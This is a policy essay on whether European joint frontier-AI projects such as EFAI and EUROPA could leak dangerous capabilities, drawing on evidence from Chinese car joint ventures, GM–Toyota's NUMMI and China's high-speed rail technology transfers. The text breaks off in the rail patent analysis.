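# Would joint development of frontier AI leak dangerous capabilities? Evidence from car, rail and chip partnerships

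## What joint development is and what could leak from it

In a joint development project, two or more companies or governments build a technology together and divide the costs and the rights to the results. This is still rare for frontier AI models, meaning those at or near the most capable level of their time. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, and each guards its methods from the others. Europe may soon try joint development. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a shared non-profit research laboratory.

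A partner who helps build an AI model sees more of it than a customer does, and may pass on what it learns to people the other partners never meant to reach. Such a leak could do more than reduce profits, because some models can find and exploit software flaws or help with biological weapons. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that multinational frontier AI development has no direct precedent. However, carmakers, train builders and chip companies have worked with foreign partners for decades, and there is a long record of what those partners learned. Using that record requires defining some terms, because people use "technology transfer" for sales, thefts and much in between.

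### Forms of cooperation

The simplest form is the joint development agreement, a contract to build something together without forming a new company. Each party's engineers stay on its own payroll. In an equity joint venture, the partners set up and own a separate company with its own staff and assets. Engineers from both sides may work in the same building for years, and they take jobs elsewhere when the venture ends or they tire of it.

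A licence is a narrower arrangement in which the owner of an existing technology lets someone else use it, usually for a fee. A field-of-use clause can limit the products or markets in which the licensee may use it. Some licences come with drawings, software and months of training, while others provide little more than a promise not to sue. A research consortium is a looser group of institutes, universities and firms, often publicly funded, in which each member does its share of an agreed programme. One example is OpenEuroLLM, whose members train language models on supercomputers across Europe and commit to publishing their data, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics.

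Most organisations that use a frontier model only buy access to it. They send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers, while the model stays with the developer. This is black-box supply, in which the maker provides a component for use but keeps its design and inner workings to itself. A country or a cloud company may also host another developer's model in its own data centres. The host then has the hardware, and perhaps the model's files, on its premises, but learns little about how to build the next model. Buying and hosting are not joint development, but both can still leak capabilities. A customer with enough answers can attempt distillation, which means training another model on those answers to copy part of the original's ability.

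Contracts for joint work usually separate background technology, which each partner brings to the project, from foreground technology, which the project creates. Suppose one firm brings a good method for cleaning data, another brings software for training on thousands of chips, and their engineers together find a better way to use both. The method and the software are background, and each owner will normally want to keep its own and lend it only for the project. The improvement is foreground, and the partners have to agree on who may use it afterwards. This distinction is easy to write into a contract but much harder to apply after two years of daily changes to the same code.

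The line is even harder to enforce in frontier AI because, as Abecassis and colleagues note, developers rely mainly on trade secrets and seldom on patents. A patent publicly records an invention and its limits, so partners can consult it in a dispute. A trade secret has value only while few people know it, and an engineer who has learned one still knows it after the contract ends.

### How a frontier model is made

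Developers first collect, filter and clean very large amounts of text, code, images and other data. They cut the text into short units called tokens, then train a series of small models to predict how a large one will behave, since a mistake at full scale is expensive. In the main training run, the model starts as an enormous set of random numbers. A program has it predict the next token in a passage, measures the error (the loss), and adjusts every number slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Afterwards the developers train the model further on worked examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and reward it for succeeding at tasks (reinforcement learning). They test it before and after release for what it can do and whether it does things it should not.

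All this takes computing power, or "compute", which comes from specialised chips called GPUs, and algorithms, the procedures for using those chips efficiently. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the leading training run of 2025, for the model Grok 4, cost about $480 million, excluding salaries. They project that the leading run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion if costs keep growing at their past rate of 2.4 times a year, and they acknowledge the limits of this method. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Copying the weights costs almost nothing because, at two bytes each, 500 billion of them take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

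A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could help cause large-scale harm. It is the easiest thing to transfer once someone has the model file. A group that could never have trained the model can run it without understanding how it works, and can also retrain it to remove the refusals its makers put in. Cars and trains offer no close parallel, because someone who steals a drawing still has to build a factory.

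Know-how, the largely unwritten knowledge of how to do something that sits in people and routines, moves more slowly. At OpenEuroLLM, Thomas van Osch of the Dutch computing organisation SURF has published an inside account of a training run, with chapters on "babysitting" the run and on what happens when the loss turns upward. Someone who has worked through a few such episodes knows things that a reader of the account does not. How much a partner gains from working beside that person depends on its absorptive capacity, its ability to understand, use and improve the technology it obtains. A partner with its own researchers and chips may need only a hint, whereas one without them may attend a year of meetings and still be unable to repeat any of the work.

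Safety practices, the routines a developer uses to test, contain and monitor a model and decide whether to release it, could spread too. Bad practices can spread without theft. If partners share a computing cluster, weak access controls at one can put all of them at risk, and staff who trained in a laboratory that skips tests under deadline pressure may think that normal and do the same at their next employer. Good practices can spread in the same way, which is one reason some people who worry about AI safety favour joint projects.

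### Agreed transfer, spillover, leak and publication

Know-how can reach a partner through agreed transfer or through spillover. Suppose firm A knows how to rescue a training run whose loss has begun to climb, and firm B does not. If the contract lists the method and A's engineers teach it to B's, that is an agreed transfer, and B has given something in return. If A never agreed to teach it, but B's staff watch A's engineers use it for a year and then apply it at B's sister company, that is spillover, meaning learning that reaches a partner or its affiliates without being part of the deal. A may object to this but have no claim against B.

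A leak, in the strict sense, occurs when technology reaches someone the contract or the law did not allow to have it. For example, a departing engineer might copy A's scripts and logs and give them to a competitor. A leak can also happen within one country. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it (a "deemed export"), so a conversation between two colleagues in a California office can break the rules if one of them lacks a licence. Finally, A may publish the method, which makes it available to everyone, including people no partner would have chosen to share it with.

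Which of these has happened determines who can sue whom, but not how much harm follows. The useful measure of harm is the counterfactual gain, which is what a partner gets from an arrangement beyond what it would soon have had without it. If B's own researchers were three months from the same method, getting it from A speeds B up by three months. Openly available models trail the best closed ones by some months, so they shrink the gain from many leaks in the same way, but not from leaks of an ability that exists only in a closed model.

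### The plans on the table in late 2026

Abecassis and colleagues, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, published their *Blueprint* in November 2025. It is addressed to "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing power but too little scale to sustain frontier development alone. By its figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. A bridge power can buy American or Chinese models, but it risks losing access to them, as foreign users did under a US order in June 2026. It can also make do with open models or back a national champion that will probably lag. The *Blueprint* considers all these options unacceptable and proposes that bridge powers build frontier models together at a few core sites, pooling chips, data and people.

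They write that any agreement must protect the intellectual property that members already have and provide for sharing what the members develop together, including "collaboratively-developed industrial secrets". They allow for different levels of participation and for national security risks, but don't say who would set the limits. They also observe that a partnership would find it harder than a single state to withhold its technology from others, because its members have differing interests. They count this as a benefit, since it spreads the gains from AI more widely. It could also spread dangerous capabilities, which seems to me the more important concern once a model can do serious harm.

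Their staffing plan also depends on the transfer of know-how. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, they count 87 who come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and they hope the partnership could bring many of them home. Researchers returning from American laboratories would bring years of tacit skill. Recruiting them would therefore also create spillover from the laboratories they left, and a court might call some of it a leak.

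The EUROPA consortium is further along. In February 2026 the European Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters (roughly, weights). On 19 June it named EUROPA the winner (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The group is led by the Italian company Domyn and is to deliver an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) reports that Domyn's partners are two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, and that the model should have about 500 billion parameters and appear in 2027. The winner gets computing time instead of money, up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs them.

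Domyn's background includes earlier models, among them one of 263 billion parameters and one of 355 billion, and a working relationship with the American chip company Nvidia, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. The new model is the foreground. Entrants to the competition had to accept open weights and an open architecture for it, and industrial participants had to be established in the EU and under EU control, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*.

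The control rule keeps foreign firms out of the consortium but does not cover its members' other partnerships. Domyn, for example, is also building a large supercomputer with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates. Its chief executive, Uljan Sharka, said in Domyn's (2026) announcement that the expertise gained from building the model mattered more than the model itself. If he is right, EUROPA's most valuable product is expertise, which no open-source licence covers and which will go wherever Domyn's engineers go.

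EFAI has more money than EUROPA but is so far less clearly defined. Its founders promise more than €1 billion to start, and private partners have committed an initial €800 million over five years, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The partners include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the American chip designer AMD. The participating countries also plan to give EFAI 100 million GPU hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously, or a little under half the number in Germany's JUPITER supercomputer. They plan to set it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body through which EU members can run shared digital projects. This would make it more like a joint venture than EUROPA is. It is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's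 *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

If the *Blueprint*'s cost projections are right, sums of this size would not pay for one leading training run in 2028. The project could still succeed, since its founders want it to look beyond large language models, and Abecassis and colleagues themselves point out that DeepSeek and Mistral came near the frontier with much less money. But the limited budget suggests that, at least in its first years, a leak from EFAI would expose research know-how more than a uniquely dangerous set of weights.

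*Frontier AI initiative*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, discusses an earlier Franco-German plan that appears to be EFAI's forerunner. It assigns the laboratory "security-sensitive and dual-use work" and calls it a lucrative target for espionage. It also recommends teams of mixed nationality and affiliation, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, so that resources flow to the best projects. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but they conflict because spillover happens fastest in mixed teams.

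### What a leak means when the partners plan to publish

Both European projects intend to give much of their work away. Once EUROPA's weights are public in 2027, there will be no point in stealing them, and a thief who copied them shortly before then would gain only a few months' head start. Whatever the partners hold back could still leak, such as privately licensed data or an early version of the model without its safety training, and so could their engineers' know-how. It is less clear how much EFAI will release, because a commitment to "open science" usually covers findings and methods and does not by itself require a laboratory to release the weights of every model it trains.

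Publishing a model with a dangerous capability, however, does everything a leak would do and spreads the capability more thoroughly, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Abecassis and colleagues expect that when open models approach the level at which closed ones now need strong protection, security agencies in the leading states will press to stop their release. They raise this as a reason not to rely on other countries' open models, but it applies equally to a European one. The Commission wants EUROPA's model to be open and to perform at the forefront of global capabilities. If the consortium falls well short of the frontier, the release adds little to what anyone can already download. If it succeeds, containing a dangerous capability depends on the test results and the decision to release, as it depends on locks and contracts elsewhere.

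Other proposals would keep the model closed. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would concentrate frontier training runs at facilities with extensive security controls. He argues that such a project could be safer and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. But several governments would have custody of weights that rivals badly want, and these could leak in the older sense of secrets reaching rivals. The *Blueprint* lets its founding members decide whether to license their models, run them centrally for members or release them openly, though it assumes a licence for illustration.

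## What partners learned in car joint ventures

Foreign carmakers have built cars in China with local partners since the 1980s, and for most of that time the law required a local partner. These partners also sell cars under their own brands, so economists can check whether something foreign engineers taught in the shared plant later appears in a car the foreign firm did not help make. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of this kind.

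### Market access in exchange for technology

China made about 2,600 passenger vehicles in 1978, the year it began to open its economy. That October a delegation from General Motors visited, and GM's chief executive, Thomas Murphy, suggested a joint venture. Deng Xiaoping, the country's leader, supported the idea, but GM's board vetoed the investment and the company did not enter China until 1997. American Motors formed a venture in Beijing in 1983, and Volkswagen formed one in Shanghai in 1984. The foreign partners contributed know-how and product lines, and the Chinese partners contributed factories and labour.

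According to the appendix to Bai and colleagues' paper, the early ventures taught the Chinese side very little. Import duty on cars was 180% or 220%, depending on the engine, and the foreign partners made money by importing complete kits of parts for outdated models, which Chinese workers assembled. The government responded in 1994 with its first industrial policy for cars. It banned kit assembly, required the ventures to open research centres, pushed them to use local parts and capped the foreign share at 50%. The Chinese partner was always a state-owned company, so the cap gave the state strong influence over which models a venture built and where it bought components. A lower cap might have given the state more control, but might also have deterred foreign firms or led them to keep their newer technology at home.

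Selected foreign carmakers could each form at most two joint ventures in China, according to the Hinrich Foundation (2025). To keep the rights to their designs separate, they assigned each product line to only one venture. Volkswagen built the Passat with the Shanghai company SAIC, and Audis and Jettas with First Auto Works (FAW).

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid governments to demand technology outright as a condition of market entry, so China capped foreign ownership of car ventures instead. Most of the ventures' contracts required the foreign firm to hand over proprietary methods, designs and other know-how, according to VoxChina's *China's Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology*. When the American Chamber of Commerce surveyed 434 companies in China for its 2018 report, 21% reported pressure to transfer technology, including 44% of those in aerospace.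 The Trump administration cited such pressure as a main reason for its tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods that year. China then promised to drop the ownership cap, and did so for electric cars in 2018 and for all passenger cars in 2022.

A foreign maker agreed, however reluctantly, to transfer what it brought into the shared plant. Bai and colleagues set out to measure the spillover from the plant into the Chinese partners' own cars.

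### Tracing what moved from the venture to the partner

Their data come from J.D. Power, a market research firm that surveys new car owners in more than 50 Chinese cities. One survey counts the problems owners report per 100 vehicles in the first 90 days, from an engine that won't start to a broken cup holder, and sorts them into nine groups. In the other, owners rate their satisfaction on ten dimensions, such as fuel economy and driving dynamics. The surveys cover models that made up over 90% of sales from 2001 to 2014, with about 110 owners per model in 2014.

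Cars from all three groups of makers improved greatly between 2001–2003 and 2014. The joint ventures' cars went from 276 problems per 100 vehicles to 95, and those of Chinese makers with no foreign partner went from 348 to 133. The own-brand cars of the joint ventures' Chinese parents, which Bai and colleagues call affiliated makers, went from 485 to 123, moving from worst to second best.

The raw numbers aren't enough to credit the foreign partners with that climb. The affiliated makers were all state-owned, and they started from a lower point, so they had more room to improve. There is also no earlier performance to compare with, because these firms sold few or no cars of their own until years after joining a venture. SAIC and FAW launched their own brands, Roewe and Besturn, only in 2006.

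Bai and colleagues got round this by comparing what each car is good at rather than how good it is overall. BMW builds strong engines, and its Chinese venture is with Brilliance. Toyota makes fuel-efficient cars and has a venture with FAW. If partners learn from the ventures, Brilliance's own cars should have relatively good engines and FAW's own cars should be relatively fuel-efficient, whatever their overall quality.

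The calculation has two steps. The first splits each car's score on each dimension into three parts:

score = that car's average for the year + the norm for its type of car on that dimension that year + a remainder

The remainder shows in which respects a car is unusually good or bad, given its general quality and how similar cars perform. In the second step, Bai and colleagues paired every Chinese-brand model with every joint-venture model sold in the same year, which made 13,946 pairs, 723 of them between affiliated makers. They then estimated how closely the Chinese car's remainder follows the venture car's, and how much more closely when the makers are affiliated.

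Comparing each car's quality in one area with the norm for that area and with the car's own average separates learning from general progress. If all Chinese engines improved because suppliers got better, the norm for engines would rise too. If Brilliance had more money and built better cars all round, each car's average would rise. After both adjustments, what remains is the similarity between the partner's strengths and the venture's.

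Chinese carmakers picked up some of their foreign partners' strengths through joint ventures. When a venture's car scored one standard deviation higher on some dimension, the affiliated Chinese maker's own cars of the same type scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese makers' cars did. The equivalent figure for two cars from the same venture is 0.584, so the partner picked up roughly 17% of the similarity between a venture's own cars. That similarity comes from the foreign firm, since the ventures' cars also share strengths with the cars the same foreign makers sell in the United States, most of all when the model has the same name in both countries.

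### Other explanations for the likeness

The early history makes it hard to believe that the likeness arose because foreign makers chose partners who were already good at the same things. In 1978 a Chinese minister travelled to Germany to court Daimler-Benz, noticed that most of the cars on the street were Volkswagens, and made a detour of some 500 kilometres to Volkswagen's headquarters. That visit led to the Shanghai venture. Chinese carmakers had almost no experience with passenger cars at the time, so they had no strengths to match. Yet the likeness appears only for ventures formed before 2000, where the estimate is 0.145, and is about zero for later ones.

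Bai and colleagues also used overlapping partnerships to test whether foreign makers picked partners that resembled them. Volkswagen chose both SAIC and FAW, and Toyota also chose FAW. If makers picked similar partners, SAIC's cars should look a little like Toyota's, though the two have no venture together. Across all such pairs, the cars were, if anything, slightly unlike each other.

The learning took a long time. Partners showed a clear similarity (0.131) in ventures at least ten years old but no detectable similarity in younger ones. Most of the older ventures were among the first formed, so this could reflect something special about the first wave. However, the same pairs of firms also grew more alike over time.

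Spillovers were strongest when both cars came from the same province, but they remained substantial when the plants were in different provinces, so the exchange of ideas and staff between nearby plants probably does not fully explain them. Household surveys gave no sign that partners designed cars for the same buyers, since the ventures' cars were much more expensive and few buyers considered both. Bai and colleagues also surveyed 400 people and found that 74% knew of the BMW venture, while only 7% knew that the French group PSA had one with Changan. The better-known partnerships did not produce more similar cars, which suggests that makers were not simply matching what customers associated with their partners, such as by focusing on engines because of a link with BMW.

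The partners hardly traded patents, either. Of 10,626 patent transfers and licences in the Chinese car industry between 2001 and 2019, 27 came from a joint venture. Bai and colleagues note that Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015) had also found few patent applications by joint ventures in China. The affiliated makers' choice of features that anyone can buy from a supplier, such as hill-start assist, bore no relation to their partners' choices. For turbochargers, direct fuel injection and dual-clutch gearboxes, which take more engineering skill to build in, there were signs of copying, but they were too weak to rule out chance. The firms seem to have shared mostly unwritten skill in design and assembly.

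The study's weakest point is its small number of firms. Randomly shuffling the partnerships among whole companies produced an effect as large as the real one 8% of the time. That is suggestive, but above the 5% threshold economists usually use. The stronger results come from shuffling individual car models, which treats cars from one company as more independent than they are.

### Workers and suppliers

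Bai and colleagues looked at people and parts as two ways this kind of know-how could spread. From LinkedIn they collected the careers of 52,898 people who had worked in the Chinese car industry, of whom 617 had moved from a joint venture to a Chinese maker. About 27% of those 617, or some 170 people, went to the venture's own Chinese parent, compared with the 9% expected if they had moved at random. LinkedIn covers only part of the workforce, but even so, a fairly small number of moves accompanied a measurable change in what the cars were good at.

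In a database of which supplier makes which component, a venture's car and its parent's car had 12 suppliers in common on average, compared with 5.4 for unaffiliated pairs. A parts maker that has learned to meet Volkswagen's standards can sell parts of the same quality to other customers, and Volkswagen has little control over this.

Statistically, worker moves account for 34% of the spillover and shared suppliers for 14%. These shares are rough. Firms that already resemble each other may also hire from each other more, so the figures don't prove that the moves caused the learning, and in earlier drafts they were very different:

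| Version of the study | Years covered | Estimated effect of affiliation | Share through workers | Share through suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2009–2014 | 5.7–16.5% of the improvement | 58% | 32% |
| November 2022 | 2007–2014 | quality higher by 3.8–12.7% | up to 54% | up to 65% |
| June 2024 | 2001–2014 | 8.3% of the improvement | 34% | 14% |

Even if both shares are right, about half the spillover happened some other way. It grew with the number of cars the venture had built, not with the partner's own output, which suggests that the partner learned by watching the venture work. A contract can restrict hiring, but it can hardly stop a half-owner from seeing how its own factory runs.

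### What the 8.3% measures

The published article's main result is that affiliation accounted for 8.3% of the quality improvement in affiliated makers' own cars from 2001 to 2014, relative to unaffiliated makers. Joint-venture cars averaged 179 problems per 100 vehicles over those years, while affiliated makers' own cars started at 498 in 2001, a gap of 319. Multiplying that gap by 0.098 gives 31 fewer problems per 100 vehicles, which is 8.3% of the affiliated makers' total improvement of 375.

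The 8.3% estimate is close to a counterfactual gain, measured against unaffiliated Chinese makers. If the foreign presence had raised every Chinese maker equally, through better suppliers and a pool of trained workers, the estimate would be zero even though the whole industry had learned a great deal from foreigners. The share of Chinese progress that came from abroad could therefore be far larger than 8.3%. The estimate also leaves out cheaper production, which a defect count doesn't measure, and everything the partners agreed to put into the ventures' own cars.

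Bai and colleagues measured how far partners copy each other's particular strengths, and their estimate also assumes that general quality passes between partners at the same rate. From 2001–2003 to 2014, affiliated makers cut their problems by 362 per 100 vehicles and unaffiliated makers by 215. The estimate attributes 31 of the difference of 147 to affiliation. The rest might come from affiliated makers catching up from a worse start, from state money, or from learning that the method cannot detect.

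The earlier estimates in the table are roughly similar in size, though they cover shorter periods and use different methods. In the 2020 version, Bai and colleagues concluded that domestic makers would have lost only a modest part of their progress if China had dropped the rule in 2009. They also reported sizeable spillovers to unaffiliated makers in the same city as a venture. In the later manuscript, which compares whole provinces, the estimated effect is still positive but too imprecise to be strong evidence.

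### Evidence that the policy backfired, and evidence that it spread further

Sabrina Howell reached a much harsher verdict in *Joint Ventures and Technology Adoption: A Chinese Industrial Policy that Backfired* (2018). She studied how carmakers responded when China introduced and tightened fuel-economy standards, which they could meet by fitting better technology or by building smaller, weaker cars. If the Chinese partners had learned much about engines from their joint ventures, they should have found it easier than other Chinese firms to fit better technology. Instead, Chinese makers cut the power, weight and price of their cars relative to foreign makers, and those with joint ventures made the largest cuts.

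Gallagher's older study, *Foreign Technology in China’s Automobile Industry*, is consistent with this. It found that the American companies' ventures had helped modernise Chinese cars, but that emissions control and fuel efficiency remained well behind European, Japanese and US levels. The foreign partners had brought little technology beyond what the market required.

Howell and Bai and colleagues measured different things, so their findings can both be true even though they seem to conflict. Howell looked at how good a car the affiliated makers chose to build when a rule forced them to act. Bai and colleagues removed each car's average quality before making comparisons, so their method would not detect it if joint ventures led the parent companies to make less effort across the board. A state company that earns half the profit on every Volkswagen it helps to build has little reason to spend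 heavily on a rival car, even while its engineers pick up some of Volkswagen's practices. A statement from Cornell University describes an active debate in China over such perverse incentives, with many people believing that the state had sheltered its carmakers for too long. If Howell is right, the 8.3% overstates what the partners gained on balance.

Across Chinese industry as a whole, the evidence suggests that joint ventures helped Chinese firms. *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, by Jiang, Keller and colleagues, used administrative data on every international joint venture in China from 1998 to 2007 and found gains for the Chinese partners and for other Chinese firms in the same industry. An earlier version, *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer* (2018), put the benefit to other firms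 at perhaps twice that from wholly foreign-owned companies. *International joint ventures and technology diffusion* also suggests that Chinese firms learn more easily from joint ventures than from wholly foreign-owned firms.

Bai and colleagues did not find that difference in the car industry. China never required joint ventures for car parts, so some parts makers there are wholly foreign and others are joint ventures. In the 2020 version of their paper, the wholly foreign parts makers passed on no less knowledge than the joint ventures. Ownership may have mattered less in car parts than in the average industry because parts makers of both kinds sell to many carmakers and train local staff.

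The 8.3% excludes gains to firms outside the partnership by construction, so those gains do not conflict with it. They matter a good deal for AI, because a member of a joint project can judge its partners before signing, but the firms that later hire the partners' staff or buy from the same suppliers are not parties to the agreement.

Jiang and colleagues also studied the effects of China's entry into the WTO in 2001, when the country eased its joint-venture requirements. Spillovers to other Chinese firms in the same industry then grew, so learning increased even as compulsion weakened. The researchers interpret this as a sign that foreign firms trusted the rules more and that the gains from their technology rose as a result. By the same logic, partners in an AI project who trust its safeguards may put more of their best work within reach of each other's engineers.

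Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015) built a model of several countries' economies in which firms own "technology capital", know-how that they can use in many places at once, and China admits foreign firms on condition that they share some of it. Their conclusions about who wins and loses depend heavily on how much productivity Chinese firms gain from the transfer. Such a model can trace a policy's effects around the world, which a study of defect counts cannot, but it has to assume how know-how moves between firms. The car data show directly that this movement was slow and partial.

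### NUMMI, where access was not enough

In 1984 GM and Toyota opened a joint venture called New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI, in Fremont, California. GM had closed its own plant there two years earlier after years of poor quality and bad labour relations. Toyota managed production under its own system and hired back many of the same workers, and within a few years their cars were among the best GM sold.

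GM was well placed to learn Toyota's production system. It owned half the company, its managers worked in the plant, and Toyota did not hide its methods. Toyota wanted to find out whether it could run its system with American workers and suppliers, and it did not need to keep the methods secret to do that. But GM's attempts to carry the system to its other American plants had largely failed after more than two decades, according to the 2022 version of Bai and colleagues' paper. The venture ended in 2010. GM eventually wrote a company-wide manufacturing system that included much of Toyota's, but only years after its managers had first seen the original work.

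The methods used at Fremont were not secret in the way a design drawing is. Any worker there could pull a cord when something went wrong, and if the problem took too long to fix, the line stopped. The cord was easy to copy, but it did nothing in a plant where managers measured themselves by the number of cars produced and workers had learned that stopping the line would get them into trouble. A manager who came back from Fremont convinced would find colleagues who had never been there, and suppliers and a union contract that suited the old way. GM lacked absorptive capacity, the ability to take in and use outside knowledge, and engineers and money could not make up for it.

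Unlike GM, the Chinese partners were starting their own brands from almost nothing, so people arriving from a joint venture had fewer settled habits to fight. The partners still needed about a decade. China's train builders, which had a strong engineering base, learned faster. For AI, the Fremont case is more discouraging about spreading safety practices than about protecting secrets. A routine for stopping a training run when something looks wrong is more like Toyota's cord than like an engine part, and a partner could watch it every day without being able to make it work at home. AI researchers who change employers bring such habits with them, but their new laboratories already have their own.

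### The flow turns round

Since the early 2020s Western carmakers have gone to Chinese firms for technology, especially in electric cars and their software. In 2023 Volkswagen agreed to pay about $700 million for roughly 5% of Xpeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, and to develop models with it for the Chinese market. They later agreed to jointly build the electronic architecture of Volkswagen's Chinese cars. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, paid about €1.5 billion for a fifth of another Chinese maker, Leapmotor, and took 51% of a new venture to sell Leapmotor's cars abroad.

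No law required the Chinese firms to share technology. They chose what to sell, so these deals were more like ordinary commercial agreements than the transfers China once extracted from foreign firms. But Beijing has begun to restrict what Chinese firms can share. In July 2025 it added methods for making certain battery materials to its list of controlled technologies, so a Chinese company now needs a licence to teach them to a foreign partner.

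## How China's railways absorbed foreign train technology

China bought high-speed trains much as it had admitted foreign carmakers, by offering a large market in return for technology. But a single ministry did all the buying, and the engineers who received the technology had already spent more than a decade trying to build such trains. Six years after the first contracts, China was running a train that it called its own design, whereas the Chinese partners in car ventures had needed about ten years before their cars showed any measurable likeness to the foreign ones.

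### One buyer and four sellers

Liu Zhijun became minister of railways in 2003, when existing lines were badly overcrowded, and proposed a "Great Leap Forward" in railway building. His ministry owned the lines, ran the trains, set the technical standards and approved the equipment, so it was the only customer for a foreign firm that wanted to sell fast trains in China.

The ministry made full use of this in 2004, when it invited bids for trains that could run at 200 km/h. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese High-Speed Rail Leapfrog Development*, foreign makers could bid only after agreeing to transfer their technology, including later improvements, to a Chinese builder. The ministry also let only two Chinese builders negotiate, Sifang in Qingdao and Changchun in the north-east, so foreign makers had to compete for partners. Bombardier could bid through its existing joint venture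 with Sifang. Siemens asked for more than the ministry would pay and won nothing, then returned in 2005 with a faster train at a lower price.

| Foreign supplier | Chinese builder | Model in China | Based on | First order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kawasaki (Japan) | Sifang, Qingdao | CRH2 | Shinkansen E2-1000 | 60 trains: 3 imported whole, 6 assembled from kits, 51 built in China |
| Alstom (France) | Changchun | CRH5 | Pendolino | 60 trains: 3 imported whole, 6 assembled from kits, 51 built in China |
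| Bombardier (Canada) | Its joint venture in Qingdao | CRH1 | Regina, a Swedish train | 40 trains, all from the joint venture |
| Siemens (Germany) | Tangshan | CRH3 | Velaro | 60 trains: 3 imported whole, 57 built in China |

The mix of imported and locally built trains also served as training for Sifang's engineers. They could take apart a finished train from Japan, then assemble six more from Japanese parts, and only then start making the parts themselves.

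Lin, Qin and Xie (2016), in *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation*, pieced together the terms of the contracts from ministry reports and interviews with engineers. A typical contract covered blueprints, manufacturing instructions, training, and joint work on adapting the foreign train to Chinese conditions. It did not include the principles behind the design or the data that supported them. Lin and colleagues write that Chinese engineers learned "the how but not the why" of building trains. A blueprint gives the exact shape of a wheel, for example, but not the results of test runs in which other shapes made the carriage shake. Engineers with the blueprint can copy the wheel exactly, but they don't know which dimensions they can safely change to make the train faster.

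Kawasaki's contract priced the technology at 0.6 billion yuan, about $72 million at the time. That was less than the price of two of the trains the ministry ordered from Sifang in 2009. Other suppliers sold the know-how for single parts. The Dalian factory, for instance, learned about electric drives and control networks from Toshiba and about gearboxes from the German company Voith. The recipients all belonged to CSR or CNR, the two state-owned groups that dominated Chinese train building. Together the groups had 33 firms in 25 cities, but only four of those firms received the complete set of methods for making a high-speed train.

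### What the engineers already knew

The contracts did not cover the reasons behind the designs, so the recipients had to work them out. How well they could do this depended on their absorptive capacity. China had been building that capacity since at least 1988, when it had a national project for the traction system, the motors and electronics that drive a train. Li Yongdong, who led a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had studied in France. When he asked his French classmates what kind of motor their high-speed trains used, they told him it was a top trade secret. Back in China, his group's first devices were too large to fit on a train, and the engineers had to learn to make them smaller.

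By 2002 a Chinese-built train, the China Star, had reached 321 km/h on a new test line between Qinhuangdao and Shenyang. Several of the factories that later received foreign technology had helped to build it. It was not reliable enough for regular service, and Liu's ministry dropped it in favour of the imports. But its builders had already struggled with the problems that the foreign blueprints solved, so they could see what was clever in a Japanese or German solution in a way that a factory that had only made ordinary carriages could not.

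The first of the new trains entered regular service in April 2007. That year Zhang Shuguang, the ministry's deputy chief engineer, declared that Chinese firms had mastered nine key technologies and ten supporting ones "after nearly three years of digestion". Caixin's *Word Games for 'Local' Train Manufacturing* (2012) questioned that claim. Zhang had an incentive to declare success early, because the whole programme depended on the promise of domestically made trains.

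In February 2008 the railway and science ministries signed an agreement to develop trains for 350 km/h. The science ministry was to fund universities and national laboratories, which would usually work with a CSR or CNR firm. Lin and colleagues call the target a significant advance on the imported technology, which they put at 250 km/h. This overstates the gap, because the Siemens train came from a family designed to run at 350 km/h in Spain.

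Sifang's CRH380A, which China presented as its own design, entered service in 2010, six years after the first contracts. Its successor, the Fuxing, followed in 2017, thirteen years after those contracts. It was built largely to Chinese standards, and outsiders rarely describe it as a copy. Without the foreign blueprints, China would surely have taken longer to develop such trains, but it would probably have succeeded, because its China Star was already running at over 300 km/h. The blueprints mostly saved China time and helped it achieve reliable mass production.

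### Patents before and after the transfer

Lin and colleagues tested whether the transfer led Chinese firms to invent more. They used railway yearbooks to list the technologies that CSR and CNR firms had received, matched the descriptions to patent classes, and counted the Chinese patents in every class, city and year from 1996 to 2011.

Lin and colleagues combined three comparisons: before and after 2004, cities with CSR or CNR firms against other cities, and the transferred technologies against all others. Comparing only before and after would mislead because patenting was soaring all over China, and comparing only cities would mislead because those with train factories were already larger and more inventive.

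effect = (growth in transferred technologies − growth in other technologies, in receiving cities) − (the same difference in other cities)

Their averages per city show how this works:

| Patents per city | 2004 | 2010 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving cities, transferred technologies | 63 | 384 | 6.1 times |
| Receiving cities, other technologies | 1,604 | 5,759 | 3.6 times |
| Other cities, transferred technologies | 12 | 53 | 4.5 times |
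| Other cities, other technologies | 243 | 858 | 3.5 times |

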